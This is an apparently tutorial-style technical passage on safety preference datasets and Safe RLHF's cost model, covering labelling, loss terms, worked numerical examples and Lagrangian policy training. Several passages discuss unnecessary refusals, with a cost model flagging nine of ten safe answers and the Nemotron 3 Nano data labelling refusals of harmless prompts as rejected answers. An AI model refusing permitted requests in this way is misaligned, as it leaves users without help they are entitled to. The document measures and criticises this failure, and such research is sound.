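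The list of harms grew from 14 categories in BeaverTails to 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF. New categories include copyright, human trafficking, environmental damage, mental manipulation and threats to national security. Controversial topics, misinformation and non-violent unethical behaviour no longer have their own categories. An opinionated answer about a politician could therefore be labelled unsafe in BeaverTails but safe in PKU-SafeRLHF, so pooling the two datasets mixes two definitions of "unsafe".

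### GPT-4's part in the labels

Human annotators made the BeaverTails labels. For PKU-SafeRLHF, more than 28 annotators worked with GPT-4, because the team found that people's labels varied considerably even after long training. GPT-4 read each prompt and answer, recommended a category and a severity level, and gave its reasons. The annotator saw this recommendation before choosing the final label. In the second stage, annotators again saw GPT-4's comments when they compared the two answers.

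GPT-4 also did the first quality check. It inspected 20% of each batch, and the team sent the batch back for relabeling if fewer than 80% of the inspected items passed. Human inspectors then sampled 10% of the batches that passed, and researchers checked a further 5% to 10% at the end. Both of these checks had a pass mark of 85%. The team added the automated check because human inspection had become the main bottleneck in BeaverTails.

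If GPT-4 misjudges a type of answer, it can recommend the wrong label to the annotator and later approve that label as inspector. Readers cannot detect such errors from the pass rates. Only the human checks protect against them, and these checks cover a small part of the data.

### Severity levels

Annotators also gave every unsafe answer in PKU-SafeRLHF a severity level, based on how far the harm reaches and who would have to deal with it.

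| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect, within the law | Simple personal measures | Letting slip a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to and including death; possibly illegal | Government or professional help | Disclosing health or financial records without permission |
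| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources | A breach that leaks millions of sensitive records |

The top level is for harm to groups, so an answer that helps someone kill one person counts as moderate. In one example from the guidelines, a pupil asks how to punish a schoolmate by force and the assistant plans a beating. The answer is graded minor because the injuries are unlikely to threaten the schoolmate's life. Harms labelled minor in this dataset are therefore not necessarily trivial, and a developer who decided to tolerate them would be tolerating that answer.

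Neither answer in the flatmate pair can be severe, because each harms one person. The hidden-app answer is probably moderate. The borrowed-phone answer could be minor, or moderate if the annotator considers secretly reading someone's messages illegal. If both are moderate, the severity levels don't distinguish the answers.

In their guidelines, Ji and colleagues tell annotators that two answers at the same severity level still differ in safety, and require them to say which is safer unless the content is highly similar. Three severity levels are too few to rank most harmful answers, so this comparison records an order that would otherwise be lost.

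### A released example with two severe answers

Ji and colleagues print two records from the dataset. In the one they call Case II, a user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both answers go along with the request and describe broadly similar methods. Answer A continues further, to what an intruder would do after getting in. The record contains the prompt, the text of both answers and these judgements:

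| Field | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety label (the paper's "meta label") | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harm categories | Endangering national security; cybercrime | Endangering national security; cybercrime |
| Severity level | Severe | Severe |
| Helpfulness preference | Preferred | |
| Harmlessness preference | | Preferred |

The first three fields are identical for the two answers, and only the preferences distinguish them. The preferences favor opposite answers, probably because the extra detail in answer A makes it both more useful to the intruder and more dangerous. In the notation used so far, A is $y_h$ and B is $y_m$.

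Only the safety labels show that the assistant should give neither answer.

The other printed record, Case I, is a mixed pair about bribing an official. Answer A explains how to do it, and annotators graded it unsafe and moderate. Answer B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. B won on harmlessness, as the labels require, but also on helpfulness. This is hard to reconcile with a helpfulness preference that disregards harm, because A does more of what the user asked. Perhaps the annotator thought a lawyer would serve the user better, or was influenced by the danger of A. One record cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that annotators do not always keep the two rankings separate.

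### How many pairs are both-harmful

The share of answers with an unsafe label limits the share of both-harmful pairs. Let $u$ be the unsafe share of answers, $h$ the share of both-harmful pairs and $m$ the share of mixed pairs. If each answer appears in equally many pairs, then

$$u = h + \tfrac{1}{2}m$$

because both answers are unsafe in a both-harmful pair and one of the two is unsafe in a mixed pair. Since $h$ and $m$ cannot add up to more than one, $h$ lies between $2u-1$ and $u$. With 57.32% of answers unsafe in the first BeaverTails release, between 15% and 57% of its pairs are both-harmful. The second release has 55.36% unsafe labels, which gives a range of 11% to 55%. The estimate of 33% from independent sampling falls inside both ranges.

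The filtering statistics that Kumar and colleagues published for 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs imply that both answers were unsafe in 81.9% of them. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. The team kept the 16.0% of pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Since the chosen answer was safe in 17.8% of pairs, both answers were safe in 1.8%. Only the rejected answer was safe in another 0.3%, so neither was safe in the remaining 81.9%. This figure is the same whether "chosen" refers to helpfulness or harmlessness, because swapping the two answers doesn't change whether both are harmful.

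The same calculation works for the Anthropic data that Kumar and colleagues filtered. The table compares the results with the shares in Meta's safety data.

| Data | Judge | Both-harmful | Mixed | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* safety data | Meta's annotators | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 43,452 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Anthropic data, 49,388 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 10% | 85% |

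The low figure for Anthropic's data is consistent with the audit that found 43.7% of preferred conversations harmful. The audit covered only the harmlessness half of the data. Kumar and colleagues describe the rejected answers in their sample as less helpful, not less safe, which suggests that many of their pairs came from the helpfulness half.

The 82% for PKU-SafeRLHF is probably far above what the dataset's own labels would give. Ji and colleagues tested a classifier that they had trained on those labels. It caught 94% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.65% of the safe ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. These results determine the unsafe share $u$ of the test answers:

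$$\frac{0.94\,u}{0.94\,u + 0.0765\,(1-u)} = 0.91 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx 0.45$$

Two other classifiers' results on the same test give nearly the same share. If the test answers resemble the rest of the dataset, at most about 45% of its pairs can be both-harmful by its own labels, roughly half of GPT-4o-mini's figure. Kumar and colleagues may have used an unusually harmful part of the data, but a stricter policy would also raise the figure. Their example of a harmful "chosen" answer is a muddled reply about hiding a licence plate, which they note the dataset labels safe.

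A third count comes from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which compares methods for making models safer. It used 63,094 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs that each have one safe and one unsafe answer. If the subset contains every mixed pair, these make up 8.6% of the data. Combined with an unsafe share of 45%, that would put both-harmful pairs at about 41%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that both-harmful pairs outnumber mixed pairs several times over, even by the dataset's own more lenient labels.

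These shares change with the model that writes the answers. Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and collected new pairs from the latest version each time. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% at the start to 2.45% after the third round. A model that safe rarely gives two harmful answers to the same prompt, unless someone looks for prompts that still draw harmful answers. From the second round on, the researchers searched for such prompts and added the ones that worked to the prompt set.

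### Llama 2's labels and its added loss

At Meta, by contrast, the annotator wrote the prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and then gave the whole pair a single safety label of mixed, both-safe or both-harmful. That label also determines whether each answer counts as safe. Because the annotator could see both answers, a bad one may have looked acceptable beside a worse one. The two-stage BeaverTails procedure guards against this by collecting the labels before anyone compares the answers.

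Meta did not grade the severity of harm, but it did use the annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. In *Llama 2*, these ratings enter the ranking loss as a margin. For a both-harmful pair in which the annotator chose the milder answer, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_m) - r(x,y_h) - m\big)$$

where $m$ here stands for the margin, which is larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". The preferred answer must now lead by more when the annotator saw a bigger difference. This gives the gap between two scores some meaning beyond how consistently annotators agree. But the margin does not remove shift invariance, so it supplies no threshold.

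Meta used the safety labels to train its safety reward model. It added a classification term to the model's loss, so that the model learned to classify each answer as safe or unsafe as well as to rank the two answers in a pair. With this term, the model recognised more of the unsafe answers in Meta's tests. Meta also trained the model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which lack the safety labels that this term needs, so those comparisons could presumably contribute only to the ranking.

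The finished safety model was much better at clear comparisons than at close ones. On Meta's safety test set, it agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs in which they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those with the weakest rating, where guessing would give 50%. The *Llama 2* report attributes the drop to subjective judgements that depend on small details. A both-harmful pair can be a clear comparison, like the flatmate answers, or a much closer one, like the two answers in Case II.

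### How later datasets use the labels

Later teams have often used safety labels to remove both-harmful pairs. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models through Top-Down Test* (2024) describes a safety reward model whose developers began with a PKU-SafeRLHF release of more than 300,000 preference records. Including the both-safe and both-harmful pairs lowered the model's performance on the developers' own test set. They read through these pairs and found the two answers hard to tell apart on safety. This suggests that such pairs can add noise, but the result depends on the test. If a test mostly measures whether the model can separate safe answers from unsafe ones, ranking the borrowed phone above the hidden app would do little to raise its score.

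The same developers added 20,034 pairs without human labels. They had GPT-3.5-turbo rate the safety of answers from several open models, then paired answers whose ratings differed by at least three points. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected answer unsafe, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs from the two datasets. This filter removed every pair with two harmful answers, but it discarded 84% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data.

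The labels in *Nemotron 3 Nano* also cover unnecessary refusals, a failure that BeaverTails would count as safe. NVIDIA's developers collected answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmless prompt, the rejected answer is an unnecessary refusal and the chosen answer is safe and helpful. A safe-or-unsafe label would mark both answers safe, so the developers had to record separately whether a refusal was warranted.

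## How the cost model combines labels and preferences

Filtering out pairs in which both answers are harmful also discards the annotators' ranking of the harms. Safe RLHF keeps these pairs and fits one network, the cost model, to both the harmlessness preferences and the safety labels. Dai and colleagues built it from LLaMA-7B, the language model underlying Alpaca-7B, by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the cost $C(y)$ of an answer $y$ to its prompt. A higher cost means more harm, and a cost above zero means the model classifies the answer as unsafe.

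### The loss, term by term

Let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. For each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_m\, C(y_m)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the more harmful answer in front because a higher cost is worse. It is small when $y_h$ costs much more than $y_m$. The other two terms use the labels. For an unsafe answer, the label term is small when the cost is well above zero. For a safe answer, the factor $s = -1$ reverses the sign, so the term is small when the cost is well below zero.

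All three terms have the form $-\log \sigma(z)$, which is 0.05 at $z = 3$, 0.31 at $z = 1$, 0.69 at $z = 0$, 1.31 at $z = -1$ and 3.05 at $z = -3$. A cost far on the wrong side of zero therefore adds a lot to the loss, and one far on the right side adds almost nothing.

The label terms remove the shift invariance that left reward models without a threshold. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but changes the other two, because each of those depends on only one cost.

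### An imagined answer with a cost of zero

Dai and colleagues show that the whole loss still follows the Bradley-Terry model. They imagine an answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. If an answer $y$ is unsafe, it is more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley-Terry probability of that judgement is

$$\sigma\big(C(y) - C(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y)\big)$$

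If $y$ is safe, $y_0$ is more harmful, and the probability is $\sigma(C(y_0) - C(y)) = \sigma(-C(y))$. In both cases, the probability equals $\sigma(s\,C(y))$, the expression inside the label terms. Each pair supplies three comparisons: $y_h$ with $y_m$, $y_h$ with $y_0$, and $y_m$ with $y_0$. The loss uses only the cost of the imagined answer $y_0$, so nobody has to write it.

On this reading, an answer's cost also determines the probability that it is labeled unsafe, which is 73% at a cost of 1 and 95% at a cost of 3.

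The imagined answer $y_0$ also links answers that annotators never compared. In the earlier example, the preferences did not determine how the refusal ranked against the two harmful answers. If all three answers have safety labels, each is compared with $y_0$, so the refusal should have a lower cost than either harmful answer. Answers to different prompts are linked too, because zero is the boundary for every prompt. This assumes that annotators apply the same standard of safety whatever the question is about.

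### How Sparrow handled comparisons with no good answer

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that answers questions and can cite web pages. Raters picked the best of several replies and could also flag all of them as low quality. The team fitted a preference model to the choices and added a loss term that pushed the scores of replies in flagged comparisons below zero.

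The flag gave negative scores some absolute meaning, but it differed from a safety label. It covered quality in general, including whether replies were off-topic or unhelpful. It applied to the whole set of replies, so it could not mark one as acceptable and another as unacceptable. Glaese and colleagues also do not describe a matching flag for sets in which every reply was good, so nothing comparable pushed the scores of good replies above zero.

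Sparrow did not use zero as a cut-off afterwards either. When choosing among candidate replies, it compared each preference score with the average score on a validation set. In reinforcement learning, the team rescaled the scores by their running mean and standard deviation. Both steps measure a reply relative to other replies, so zero loses any fixed meaning.

For harm, Glaese and colleagues trained a separate network on raters' yes-or-no judgements to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, such as a ban on threats. The team therefore had one model for comparisons and another for absolute judgements, and added their outputs when training Sparrow. Safe RLHF's cost model combines both kinds of judgement in a single score, which ranks two harmful answers and also shows that neither is acceptable.

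### A both-harmful pair worked through

If the cost model gives the hidden app a cost of 1 and the borrowed phone a cost of −1, the gap of 2 gives a pairwise loss of 0.127. Both answers are labelled unsafe, so the label terms are 0.313 for the app and 1.313 for the phone, and the full loss is 1.75. Raising both costs by 2, to 3 and 1, leaves the pairwise loss at 0.127 but reduces the label terms to 0.049 and 0.313, and the full loss to 0.49. The label terms therefore make the loss lower when the milder harm also has a cost above zero.

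The same costs suit some labels and not others:

| Costs of $y_h$ and $y_m$ | Both unsafe | $y_h$ unsafe, $y_m$ safe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | **0.49** | 1.49 | 4.49 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.75 | **0.75** | 1.75 |
| −1 and −3 | 4.49 | 1.49 | **0.49** |

The two costs differ by 2 in every row, so preferences alone cannot determine which row is best. With the labels, the best row has both costs above zero if both answers are harmful, one cost on each side of zero if only one is harmful, and both costs below zero if both are safe.

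The gradient shows how training gets there. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. In the pairwise term, $z$ is $C(y_h) - C(y_m)$, which falls as $C(y_m)$ rises, so the sign flips and the term contributes $+\sigma(C(y_m) - C(y_h))$. The label term for the milder answer contributes $-\sigma(-C(y_m))$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_C}{\partial C(y_m)} = \sigma\big(C(y_m) - C(y_h)\big) - \sigma\big(-C(y_m)\big)$$

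Training lowers a cost when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. If both costs start at zero, the gradient for the borrowed phone is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the preference pushes its cost down and the label pushes it up with equal strength. For the hidden app, both terms push the cost up, and the gradient is −1. The first step therefore raises the app's cost and leaves the phone's unchanged.

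Once the app's cost reaches 1, the two forces on the phone no longer balance. The phone's gradient is 0.269 − 0.5 = −0.231, so its cost begins to rise too. The preference pushes the phone's cost down less strongly because the app's cost is already higher, while the label pushes it up as strongly as before. The forces balance again only where $C(y_m) = \tfrac{1}{2} C(y_h)$, so training draws the milder answer's cost towards half of the other answer's cost, which is above zero.

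A real network differs from this in two ways. Its new layer starts with random weights, so the costs do not start at exactly zero. It also computes both costs with the same weights, and two answers about spying on a flatmate have much in common, so a training step that raises the app answer's cost will probably raise the phone answer's cost too.

Without a penalty on their size, both costs would keep growing. In their second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared cost, which gives the pair a definite solution. The table shows where the two costs would settle under that penalty if the model could set each one freely and had only this pair to fit.

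| Terms in the loss | Hidden app | Borrowed phone |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Labels only | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Preference and labels | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Training on the preference alone gives the borrowed-phone answer a cost below zero, so a developer would mistake it for a safe answer. With the labels alone, both answers get the same cost, which is above zero. Only the full loss, which combines the preference and the labels, classifies both answers correctly and ranks them.

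### How accurate the fitted models were

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds. They also trained a unified model on equal amounts of data from each round to compare the assistants on one scale. They tested each model on held-out data.

| Cost model | Ranks the two answers correctly | Classifies an answer as safe or unsafe correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
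| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

These are 2023 results for models with seven billion parameters, and a larger or newer model might do better at both tasks.

The models were better at classifying answers than at ranking them in every round. They ranked three out of four pairs correctly, which is a limited success, but the crowdworkers' disagreements about safety suggest that many pairs had no clear order to learn.

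Accuracy on both-harmful pairs alone was probably lower than these ranking figures. The test pairs include mixed pairs, where the annotation rules already fix the order and a model that classifies well will usually order the answers correctly. If, for illustration, 30% of the first-round test pairs were mixed and the model ordered 97% of those correctly, an overall accuracy of 74.47% would imply about 65% accuracy on the remaining pairs, in which both answers have the same label.

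Classification accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round, perhaps because the researchers had begun adding harder prompts. If most answers in a later round were safe, a model that labeled every answer safe would have scored well, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors were missed harms or false alarms.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, provides a rough check of the zero point. The unified cost model scored almost equal numbers of its answers to the evaluation prompts above and below zero. This is close to the 53% that human annotators labelled harmful, though the totals could also match if the cost model's errors cancelled out.

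### Zero cost against human grades

Ji and colleagues tested the zero point more directly for PKU-SafeRLHF. They collected answers from several language models, including some unlike those that had supplied the training data. Annotators graded each answer's safety on a roughly four-point scale, where lower grades meant greater harm and grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe. When the researchers compared these grades with the cost model's scores, zero cost fell between grades 3 and 4, the boundary between unsafe and safe answers on the human scale.

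Among unsafe answers, the cost model also gave higher costs to those graded as worse. This matters for both-harmful pairs because a model could separate safe from unsafe answers at zero and still give every harmful answer much the same cost. The costs followed the grades even across prompts, which the loss does not require, since preferences compare only answers to the same prompt.

The comparison describes a general trend, and the scores at each grade are scattered around it. Even if the trend crosses zero in the right place, many individual answers could have scores on the wrong side of zero.

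### A missing term in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper

Ji and colleagues print a different formula for the cost model in the arXiv version of their paper. It contains only the two label terms:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_m\, C(y_m)\big)$$

Taken literally, this describes an ordinary classifier, which is not trained on the harmlessness preferences. Nothing in its training would lead it to score the hidden app above the borrowed phone.

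The text around the formula describes a different loss. The sentence introducing the formula says the researchers added classification terms to the pairwise comparison loss, and a later passage says the cost model was trained with a pairwise ranking loss. Ji and colleagues refer readers to Dai and colleagues for the original description of the algorithm, and the formula there has all three terms. The page for the released model, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, also describes it as a preference model.

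The printed formula most likely omits the pairwise term by mistake. But the paper's wording doesn't prove what the training program computed, so anyone who wants to reproduce the model should check the released code. A developer who copied the printed formula would get the "labels only" row of the table above.

### Does the preference term push safe answers above zero?

The pairwise term applies to every pair, including pairs of harmless answers. If annotators rank a bare refusal as slightly more harmful than a refusal with advice, the loss raises the bare refusal's cost. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the answer was paired with an even safer one.

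A prompt with $K$ answers has $K$ safety labels but $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs. Five answers, for example, give five labels and ten comparisons, and the ratio of comparisons to labels grows with $K$. Pandit and colleagues conclude from these counts that the comparisons eventually outweigh the labels.

They illustrate this with two safe answers. The safer one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has a cost $C_2$ that the model must choose. They weight the comparison between the two answers by 10 and the label on the second by 5, as for a prompt with five answers:

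$$-10 \log \sigma(C_2 + 0.9) - 5 \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

The lowest value is at $C_2 \approx 0.1$. The answer is labelled safe, but its cost is above zero.

The example's result depends on how often each label is counted. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair carries two label terms, one for each answer. If a prompt has five answers and all ten pairs enter the training data, each answer's label counts four times, once for every pair that contains it. That makes 20 label terms for ten comparisons, and the ratio stays at two to one however many answers the prompt has. With equal weights on the comparison and the label, the minimum of the example's loss moves to $C_2 = -0.45$, which correctly classifies the answer as safe.

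Relying on the ten comparisons is also questionable, because only one of the ten pairs formed from the five answers compares these two with each other. The second answer appears in three other pairs, and when the other answer in the pair is unsafe, the comparison pushes the second answer's cost down.

Even with the paper's weights of 10 and 5, a model would not keep the first cost at −0.9, because it could set the costs to −10 and −5, which satisfy both the ranking and the labels. This would reduce the expression that Pandit and colleagues minimise from about 6.9 to 0.1. A penalty on large costs would limit how far the costs could move, so the weights could still cause problems in a model with a strong penalty.

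With the published loss, the following argument holds for any number of answers. Suppose the costs minimize the loss, but some safe answer still has a cost above zero. Take the safe answer with the highest cost.

- In any pair where it is the more harmful answer, the other answer must be safe too, because annotators had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. The other answer's cost is then no higher, so the comparison pushes upwards with a strength of at most 0.5. The label in the same pair pushes downwards with a strength of more than 0.5.
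- In any pair where it is the milder answer, the comparison and the label both push downwards.

The total push is downwards, so the costs had not settled. The same reasoning in reverse shows that no unsafe answer can settle below zero. The argument still holds with a penalty on squared costs, because the penalty pushes every cost towards zero and never past it.

The argument assumes that each answer has one label, that the rankings are consistent with the labels, and that the model can set every cost separately. Real networks cannot set every cost separately, and the classification accuracies of 84% to 96% show that they make mistakes, but minimizing the loss does not require these mistakes. The objection is correct that the pairwise term separates two harmless answers, but it does so below zero, where both still count as safe.

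*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes a notation error in a further calculation, on a mixed pair. The safe answer has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61, so the model ranks them correctly, but Pandit and colleagues report a loss of 12.2 and conclude that Safe RLHF penalizes a correct model. They put the safe answer in the position that Dai and colleagues reserve for the more harmful one, which reverses the comparison. With the answers in the right positions, the loss is 0.44. Even in the reversed order, the formula gives about 4.0, not 12.2.

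### A classifier in place of the cost model

Pandit and colleagues also found, independently of these calculations, that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words even in harmless answers. In one example, a user asked how to trick people into giving up government data, and the answer was a refusal that described the practice as dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored the refusal at 0.70, and any score above zero counts as unsafe.

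Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safety labels, without comparisons. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a later model that Meta had already trained for safety, and retrained its last six layers on 2,500 labelled answers. The data included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless answers with alarming words. Annotators labelled an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1.

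To compare the models on equal data, the team retrained the classifier on Safe RLHF's training set and tested both on 1,000 held-out answers.

| Model | Safe answers recognised | Unsafe answers recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| Classifier | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

The cost model's 57.8% is far below the 84% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported for theirs. It caught every unsafe answer but also flagged nine out of ten safe ones, as would happen if all its costs were too high by some amount. The loss could cause such a shift, but so could using the model on answers unlike its training data or formatting the prompts differently. The shift would not change how the model ranks answers, and a developer could correct much of it by moving the threshold. The comparison changes both the loss and the underlying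 language model, so a cleaner test would train the same model twice on the same data, with and without the pairwise term.

Another result is consistent with a misplaced threshold. Out of 1,000 answers from an assistant trained with Safe RLHF, the cost model labeled only 94 as safe, while the classifier labeled 786 as safe. Human experts agreed with about 91% of the safe labels from each, so the cost model rejected hundreds of answers that the experts considered safe.

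Pandit and colleagues then trained assistants with each scorer. In the training objective, they also replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over its limit. They trained all four combinations of scorer and objective to separate the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and to a selection of the team's own test prompts.

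| Scorer | Training objective | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Safe answers, own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Safe RLHF cost model | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| Classifier | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Changing only the scorer raised the share of safe answers by 14 points on JailbreakBench and 11 points on the team's own prompts. Much of this gain could come from the training data, since the classifier had learned from a collection of jailbreaks that the cost model had not been trained on. Human judges also preferred the full new method to Safe RLHF in comparisons over 1,172 prompts, with win rates of 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness.

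Dai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about classifiers two years earlier. They trained an assistant using a safety classifier's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) as the cost. When GPT-4 compared answers with those of Alpaca-7B, this assistant showed a much smaller improvement in harmlessness than one trained with the full cost model. In their account, the preferences give training a direction to move in, and the labels show when the assistant is safe enough. This too is a 2023 result for a 7B model.

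The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Pandit and colleagues counted safe answers, so an assistant that moved from the hidden app to the borrowed phone would not score any higher. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was less harmful, so the same move would count as an improvement. Alpaca-7B also started out giving harmful answers to about half the prompts, which left a lot of room for this kind of improvement.

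A classifier doesn't learn which answer in a both-harmful pair is worse. Its training gives the hidden app and borrowed phone answers the same target, so any difference between their scores reflects its confidence that each is unsafe. A vague description of a serious harm could score lower than an explicit description of a minor one. Turning the scores into probabilities also shrinks the differences between high scores. Raw scores of 2.5 and 5.4 become 0.92 and 0.996, which differ by less than 0.1.

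In the earlier example, the starting model recommends the app 50% of the time and the phone 40%. Suppose the only reward in training is the negative of the cost, with $\beta = 1$. If both answers have a cost of 3.4, as with labels only, they become rarer by the same factor, and the app remains 1.25 times as likely as the phone. If the app has a cost of 5.4 and the phone 2.5, the phone becomes about 15 times as likely as the app. The difference matters little if the assistant almost always refuses, but it determines how bad the remaining failures are.

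Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their safe-or-unsafe labels do not capture degrees of harm, and they suggest adding severity scales. Some pairs would still tie on such a scale, such as the two severe answers about the government database.

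## How Safe RLHF trains the policy against the zero point

A cost model only scores answers. To change what the assistant writes, Dai and colleagues trained the policy on two scores at once: the cost $C(y)$ and a reward $R(y)$ from a second model, which they fitted to the helpfulness preferences. Ideally, the policy would be as helpful as possible and would never give an answer with a cost above zero:

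$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt and every answer the policy gives}$$

If the cost model is right, a refusal to the flatmate question meets this condition and neither way of spying does. But a condition on every answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, which works with averages over sampled answers. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a limit on the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le b$. They set $b$ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third.

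A standard technique for problems with a limit is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is that price, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y)] - b\big)$$

If the average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and minimizing over $\lambda$ pushes $\lambda$ up, which increases the penalty on cost. If the average is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and training can focus on helpfulness.

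### How the two updates alternate

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the two models score them, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise the combined score

$$\frac{R(y) - \lambda\, C(y)}{1 + \lambda}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the score from growing with the multiplier $\lambda$. Cost has half the weight when $\lambda = 1$ and two thirds when $\lambda = 2$. Dai and colleagues also split the penalty for moving away from the starting model evenly between reward and cost, so its strength doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

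The multiplier then changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C}_k - b)$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. In the second round, $\lambda$ started at 0.5, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −2. It exceeds the limit by 1, so the logarithm rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.02$ and the multiplier goes from 0.500 to 0.510. The average answer already counts as safe here, but the pressure still grows because the limit is stricter than zero. At an average cost of −5, the multiplier would fall to 0.480.

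With the first-round settings ($\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, limit 0) and an average cost that stays at 5, the multiplier grows quickly, reaching 1.05 after one update and 1.94 after ten. Using the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. The extra factor $\lambda_k$ makes large multipliers change faster than small ones, so a multiplier that has decayed to 0.01 would grow by only 0.05% per update at the same average cost. A policy that became harmful again after a long safe stretch would therefore be penalized only lightly at first.

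### Why the multiplier needs a meaningful zero

The zero point matters when the multiplier is updated, because the update compares the average cost with a fixed number. While the multiplier is held fixed, shifting every cost equally leaves the trained policy unchanged. A cost model fitted to preferences alone could place every cost 100 points higher. A policy that had met the limit would then break it, and the sign of the average cost would not indicate whether the policy was safe.

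The flatmate question shows the effect, with the same starting model (50% app, 40% phone, 10% refusal) and $\beta = 1$. The helpfulness rewards are 2 for the app, 1 for the phone and −1 for the refusal. Training on the preference alone gave the two harmful answers costs of 2 and −2, and a refusal that annotators never compared with them has a cost of 0. With labels, the harmful answers had costs of 5.4 and 2.5, and a refusal labelled safe might have a cost of −3. The table shows where the multiplier and the policy settle.

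| Cost model | Limit | Final multiplier | Hidden app | Borrowed phone | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0 | 0.32 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Preference and labels | 0 | 1.07 | 15% | 32% | 53% |
| Preference and labels | −1.8 | 2.0 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

In the first row, the average cost is zero because the costs of the phone answers cancel those of the app answers, so the multiplier stops rising even though 98% of the answers help the user spy. With the labelled costs, the same multiplier of 0.32 would leave the average at about 3.5, so the multiplier would keep rising.

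Even with the safety labels, the policy favours the milder harm. As long as the multiplier is positive, the phone answer is penalised less for cost than the app answer, by $2.9\lambda$ before the division. In the second row, the phone answer is about twice as likely as the app answer, although it started out less likely. But its cost is also above zero, so it still counts as a violation. A policy that replaced every app answer with a phone answer would have an average cost of 2.5, still over the limit. Training keeps pushing the average cost down until it meets the limit, which here requires refusals.

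A policy can meet the limit and still give harmful answers. In the second row, 47% of the answers are harmful, but the policy meets the limit because the refusals, each with a cost of −3, offset them. The stricter limit in the third row reduces the harmful share to 20%.

### Three rounds of training

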